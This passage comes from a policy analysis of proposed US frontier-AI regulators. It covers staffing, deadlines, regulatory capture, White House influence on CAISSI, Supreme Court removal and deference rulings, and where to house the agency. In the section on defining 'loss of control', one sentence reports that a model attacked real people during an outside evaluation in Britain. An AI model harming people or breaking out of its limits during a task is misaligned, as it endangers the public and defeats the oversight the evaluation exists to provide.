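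The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's deadlines would be too long for AI. To speed up the commission, President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. A developer would probably replace a frontier model long before a review of that length ended.

### Hiring people who could work at a lab

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale capped at a little under $200,000 a year. A senior researcher at a frontier lab can earn well over $1 million, including stock. Some people will accept the lower pay for a few years because they care about the work, but a regulator shouldn't rely on finding 40 of them.

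Since 1989, Congress has let banking regulators set their own pay scales so they can compete for examiners. The June draft would have let the testing center pay critical technical experts above the General Schedule, but the summary of the July bill lists no such power. Paying 40 experts an extra $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That would raise the $59 million estimate by about a third, to $79 million, which is still less than the June draft authorized.

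Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, which is too slow for a lab researcher with other offers. When candidates are scarce, agencies can use direct-hire authority to skip some of the usual competitive steps. Another program lets them borrow people from universities and nonprofits for up to four years, but not from AI companies.

When an agency borrows experts, it can be unclear who is making the decisions. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that, under the June draft, every temporary fellow and the head of the agency would certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions." A fellow could therefore design a test of a model's biological weapons risk, but a permanent official would have to decide whether the result justified restricting the model. This division is sensible as long as the official understands the test.

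Experts from the labs often own stock in their former employers. Federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so an engineer with $3 million of OpenAI shares could not help decide whether to restrict an OpenAI model. The government can let new officials defer the tax on selling their shares, but shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and the company may have to approve the sale. Congress could require covered developers to buy back the shares of anyone who leaves to join the regulator, at the price of the last funding round.

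Staff also leave the regulator to work for AI developers. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, but they can usually advise the company behind the scenes. A six-month ban on working for any covered developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. If the regulator kept paying former staff during the ban, at $100,000 each, ten departures a year would cost $1 million.

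Security clearances are another obstacle to testing models on nuclear weapons topics. A high-level clearance often takes six months or more, and many of the best AI researchers generally can't get one because they aren't US citizens. Khan points out that even cleared staff can use the government's classified knowledge to evaluate models only if agencies can share it, and that the arrangements for sharing it do not exist in usable form.

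The regulator would also become a target. It would hold unredacted reports on security weaknesses at every leading lab, so a spy who broke in once could learn how to steal from all of them. In 2015, the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The July text would reduce the risk by limiting incident and risk reports to officials who need to know their contents. The regulator could also leave the most sensitive evidence on the companies' premises and have its staff read it there, so a breach of the regulator wouldn't expose it.

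### How much changes before the rules apply

METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's tasks mostly involve software. At the estimated rate, the time horizon would double more than three times during a one-year delay.

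| Delay after enactment | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's main rules | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| FRONTIER Act's frameworks and audits | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI draft | 18 | 5 | 32 times |

METR found that public models could complete tasks that take people up to about 27 hours. If the trend continued for 18 months, the figure would be 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The trend might slow, but even if the figure doubled only every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time. Officials who wrote a rule for the models that existed when Congress passed the law would then still be applying it to very different ones.

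The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes." The 18 months would give the government time to hire people and develop standards. But some of the bill's requirements don't need new standards, so companies could report incidents and admit government evaluators within weeks, while CAISSI worked on the harder question of which test results are acceptable.

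The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, by contrast, may be too short. In that time, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for modifications to models and frameworks. Each rule has to go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, collects the public's objections and answers the important ones. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average.

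On the day the bill became law, the new Under Secretary would have no experienced staff to write the rules. If hiring took 100 days, the team would have 80 days left before the deadline. A 60-day comment period would leave 20 days to draft three complicated rules and answer every serious objection. A company could then sue the agency for ignoring its comments.

Missing the deadline would harm some parts of the law more than others. Large developers would have to publish frameworks within a year even if the Under Secretary had not finished the minimum requirements, because the bill itself lists what a framework must contain. The IVO system could not start until its licensing rules were written.

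Congress could solve much of this by authorizing interim rules that take effect immediately and letting the agency revise them after hearing objections. The first rules could copy requirements that companies already meet in California or Europe. Khan thinks the government could start the transparency requirements in OpenAI's framework sooner than the rest of it, because templates already exist.

### Capture by the industry

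Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks made this kind of charge when he called Amodei's November plan for pacing AI development "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December.

The charge has some merit. A yearly fee of $7.4 million is trivial for Anthropic, but it would take more than 40% of the revenue of a lab that earns $17 million a year. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's framework could make it expensive for start-ups to reach the frontier. Whether they do depends on where the law sets its threshold and who pays. Setting fees in proportion to spending, with no fee below the threshold, would remove most of the advantage for large companies.

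But a company's self-interest doesn't show that a rule is bad. A better test of regulatory capture is whether the rule would burden established companies at least as much as newcomers, and whether it still makes sense when someone else proposes it. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside Anthropic and let the government block its training runs, which would be a large burden to accept just to hinder a start-up. Several members of Congress with no stake in Anthropic have also proposed outside testing.

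A regulator can also become too lenient because it depends on companies for knowledge. AI rules will need frequent updating, and an agency that keeps revising its standards is, in Khan's words, "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it." In AI that party is nearly always a developer. Notice and comment lets critics answer the companies in public, which is an argument for keeping it even though it is slow. Khan also notes that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The estimate that 74 staff would be enough for eight companies supports her view.

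### CAISSI and the White House

The government's own testing center has lost two directors since April. According to ABC News, the first lost the job within days of starting that month, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

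In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. Similarly, two former officials told the Associated Press in November (in a report carried by ABC News) that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

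These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that anybody changed a test result. Some supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and money, which it needs. A president also has a legitimate interest in learning quickly that a model can attack power stations.

Officials who want to help or punish a company could influence a finding before outsiders see it. Publication is the best protection against this, but the center has stopped publishing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes its crash-test data, so an official who wanted to favor a carmaker would have to explain away the results. Congress could require CAISI to publish its methods and results on a fixed schedule, with dangerous details removed, and to record every White House contact about a particular company's model. An inspector general could then compare the published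 version with the original.

### The President's power to remove officials

For most of the last century, Congress tried to protect regulators by putting them in commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, it overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

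The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Court counted three of the trade commission's activities as executive power: issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. A strong AI regulator would do at least one of these. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition," which an AI commission would lack.

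The decision changes little for the FRONTIER Act, which does not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the president can already dismiss the Secretary. The case matters more to anyone who hoped for an AI regulator modeled on the NRC. The president dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of that commission's members, a year before the ruling.

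Congress can still make interference harder. It could require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, which the July bill doesn't do. The Congressional Research Service also suggests rules on how many members of a commission must be present or agree before it acts. If three of a commission's five members were from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party for every decision.

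Under such a rule, two members could keep a dangerous model on the market in an emergency by refusing to vote. A president who opposed regulation could also dismiss two members and leave the commission unable to act. The number of votes required should therefore depend on the decision. One official could impose a short emergency stop, subject to quick court review, while weakening a safety standard would take four votes. If the commission had too few members to vote, the existing standards would stay in force.

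Testing could also be separated from enforcement. A body that only tested models and published the results, without issuing rules or bringing cases, would have a better argument for protecting its leaders from removal. That argument might still fail, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Even so, the split would be useful because the enforcement agency would find it awkward to ignore a published result.

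### How precisely Congress has to write

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still consider the agency's view. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly, rather than substituting their own definition.

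The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to define some terms but not others. The Under Secretary must write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so reasonable criteria should survive in court. But the Act doesn't define "loss of control" or require anyone to define it. The Under Secretary might issue a rule saying that a model is out of control if it attacks real people during an outside evaluation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Britain. A developer could challenge that rule, and a judge who knew little about AI might choose a narrower meaning. Adding "as the Under Secretary defines by regulation" to the Act would largely prevent this.

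Broad wording works less well for the regulator's powers over companies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. A court would probably strike down an order to stop training a model if the Under Secretary relied on a general clause about carrying out the law. Rep. Trahan's office itself calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow." Congress should therefore spell out each order the regulator may give and expressly authorize the regulator to set technical definitions, which will need frequent revision.

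Proofreading matters too. The July text numbers its definitions, but later sections refer to them by letter. The clause on modifications points to "subsection (t) of section 2," which doesn't exist. A judge would probably work out that this means the twentieth definition, "substantial modification," because T is the twentieth letter. But a company with good lawyers could still use the mistake to gain a few weeks.

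### Choosing a department

| Home | Proposed in | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI draft | Existing agreements and experience testing models | Also promotes American business |
| Energy | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | National laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear secrets | Little experience regulating software companies |
| Homeland Security | Lieu–Moran bill | Round-the-clock response to cyberattacks | Little experience evaluating AI models |
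| New agency | Possible later step under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A single mission and its own pay scale | Slow to set up |

Commerce could start soonest, because CAISSI already tests models there. But it would be both promoting and regulating AI, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Congress split that commission in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had compromised safety, and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. A Secretary of Commerce who promotes American AI to foreign governments might hesitate to announce that a leading model is too dangerous to use.

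The Energy Department is best equipped to run the most secret tests. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge whether a model's advice about a bomb would work. According to AGORA's text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the department's testing program is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from a nonprofit that campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, says the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. It adds that the program would not cover training or internal use.

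Homeland Security would be strongest after an attack has begun, because its cybersecurity agency already helps victims contain break-ins. But that agency lost around a third of its staff in 2025 and has not finished the cyber-incident rule that Khan criticizes.

A new agency would have a clear purpose and no industry to promote, but it would need an office, computers, lawyers and a leader before it could start work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, which was fast for a new regulator. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon of AI models would grow tenfold in a year. After *Slaughter*, a new agency would probably be no more independent of the president than an office in the Commerce Department.

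Committee politics may influence the choice as much as any of these factors. According to LegiScan, the FRONTIER Act went to both the House science committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither is likely to give up its share of oversight willingly.

For now, the best place for the regulator is probably the Commerce Department, separate from the offices that promote exports. The regulator could pay the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear and biological tests, much as in the June draft, and call on Homeland Security when a model is involved in an attack. Congress could write the regulator's budget, pay scale and publication duties into the law from the start, so that the whole organization could later move into a separate agency without rehiring its staff.
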